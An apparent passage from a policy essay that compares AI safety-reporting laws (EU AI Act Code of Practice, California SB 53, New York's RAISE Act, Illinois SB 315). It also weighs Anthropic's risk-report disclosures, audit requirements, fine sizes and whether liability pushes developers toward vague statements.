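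Anthropic also has some control over when outside review of its risk reports becomes compulsory. Under its policy, it plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review them once its models reach the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether the models have reached it, so wrongly deciding that they haven't would also delay the review most likely to expose the mistake. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about an early warning shows that this is a real possibility. A fixed date for the first compulsory review would avoid the problem.

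### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require some of these practices. The four main laws are broadly similar but differ in who sees the report and what happens if it is wrong.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties of a large developer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks. Those who sign the Code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
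| California, SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

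The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires more argument in its "model report" than the American laws require in their reports. A developer has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Stein-Perlman and others found that system cards lacked this statement. The developer also has to update the report if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined, so a discovery like the classifier gap could require a correction.

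The public may see only a summary of the model report, but the Commission can hold the developer to claims that were not published. It can ask for further information, test the model itself and restrict its sale, and it can fine the developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Under California's SB 53, a developer of frontier models may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also may not mislead about whether they are following their own framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The state can also penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its framework, which makes the company's published promises close to legal duties.

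Illinois copied the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that private citizens can't sue under the Illinois law, and Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Someone harmed by a misleading report would have to persuade the attorney general to act or find another law to sue under.

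The Illinois law also makes it harder to change a threshold without public notice. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. Anthropic could still have rewritten CB-2 under this rule, but it would have had to justify the change publicly, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would have applied to that justification.

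The most novel part of the Illinois law is its audit requirement, which neither California nor New York has, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary from the software distributor Carahsoft. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the report. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on the auditor's access and on how long records must be kept.

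Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying their reports, as the EU already requires of large online platforms. It is right about the direction, but readers could expect too much from the audits. The auditor checks whether a developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor could discover that the developer never ran a test it had promised, but has no duty to decide whether the developer's models are safe. A developer could therefore pass the audit by fully following a weak framework.

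Two bills introduced in California in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. SB 813 would let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI systems, and its original version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

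The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers some of the same topics, including internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Breaking it would cause a company some embarrassment but would not be illegal, unlike skipping an Illinois audit.

It is too early to judge these laws by their enforcement. The New York and Illinois penalties don't apply to anything published in 2026. By the end of the year, California's law had been in force for only 12 months, and the Commission had been able to impose fines for less than five months. For now, much of the pressure comes from politicians' letters, like those from Casar's office, which can produce information but carry no penalty for incomplete answers.

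The American fines may also be too small to matter by themselves. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company $1.5 billion. If a candid report would delay a release by a month and cost a developer $100 million in sales, a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't persuade it to be candid. The threat of an official finding that it misled the public might persuade it, especially if it sells shares, because investors can sue over misleading statements that affect the price.

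### Does liability make reports vaguer?

If a company can be punished for a false statement, its lawyers will prefer statements that can't be false. "We consider the risk to be low and continue to monitor it" is safer for the company than "we expect fewer than three incidents of this kind by June", but much less useful to everyone else. A law that punishes a developer for breaking its own framework might similarly encourage it to promise little.

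There is some evidence of such caution. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI notes that some of Anthropic's current recommendations for the whole industry used to be unilateral commitments.

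Anthropic gives other reasons for these choices. It doesn't want to be bound by promises that its competitors ignore, and it thinks the science is changing too fast to set detailed tests in advance. Both reasons are plausible, and the company was revising its promises long before SB 53 existed. So the wording is only weak evidence for the objection.

However, SB 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from being specific about its failures. In its August risk report, published while the law was in force, the company disclosed that its filters had been off for 11 months, that it had exposed its models' reasoning to graders, and that its February rating had been too favourable. One unusually open company doesn't show how others will behave, and TNW observes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

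The good-faith exception probably helps, because without it a company that corrected an old mistake would be admitting wrongdoing and would have a reason to keep quiet. The exception lets Anthropic admit that "very low" was wrong in February and argue that the rating was reasonable given what it knew then. It protects a company less if the company had reason to know better, for example because an employee had already warned that the filters were off.

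The best reply to the objection that fines for false statements encourage vagueness is to penalise missing information too. Suppose a precise claim has a 10 per cent chance of proving wrong, and the fine for any false statement is $1 million. A developer can then expect to lose $100,000 by being precise and nothing by being vague. If the law exempts honest mistakes, the expected cost of precision falls to nearly zero. If it also fines developers $1 million for leaving out a required detail, and regulators catch half of such omissions, vagueness has an expected cost of $500,000, which gives the developer a financial reason to be precise.

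The EU's Code comes closest to holding developers to their claims, because developers who follow it state when their reasoning would stop being valid. Officials would still have to reject conditions that could never occur. The American laws require summaries of risk assessments, which can be written in more general language. Illinois could limit such language by having auditors list any promise in a developer's framework that was too vague to test. A developer whose promises gave the auditor almost nothing to check could then no longer present a clean audit as proof that it had kept them.
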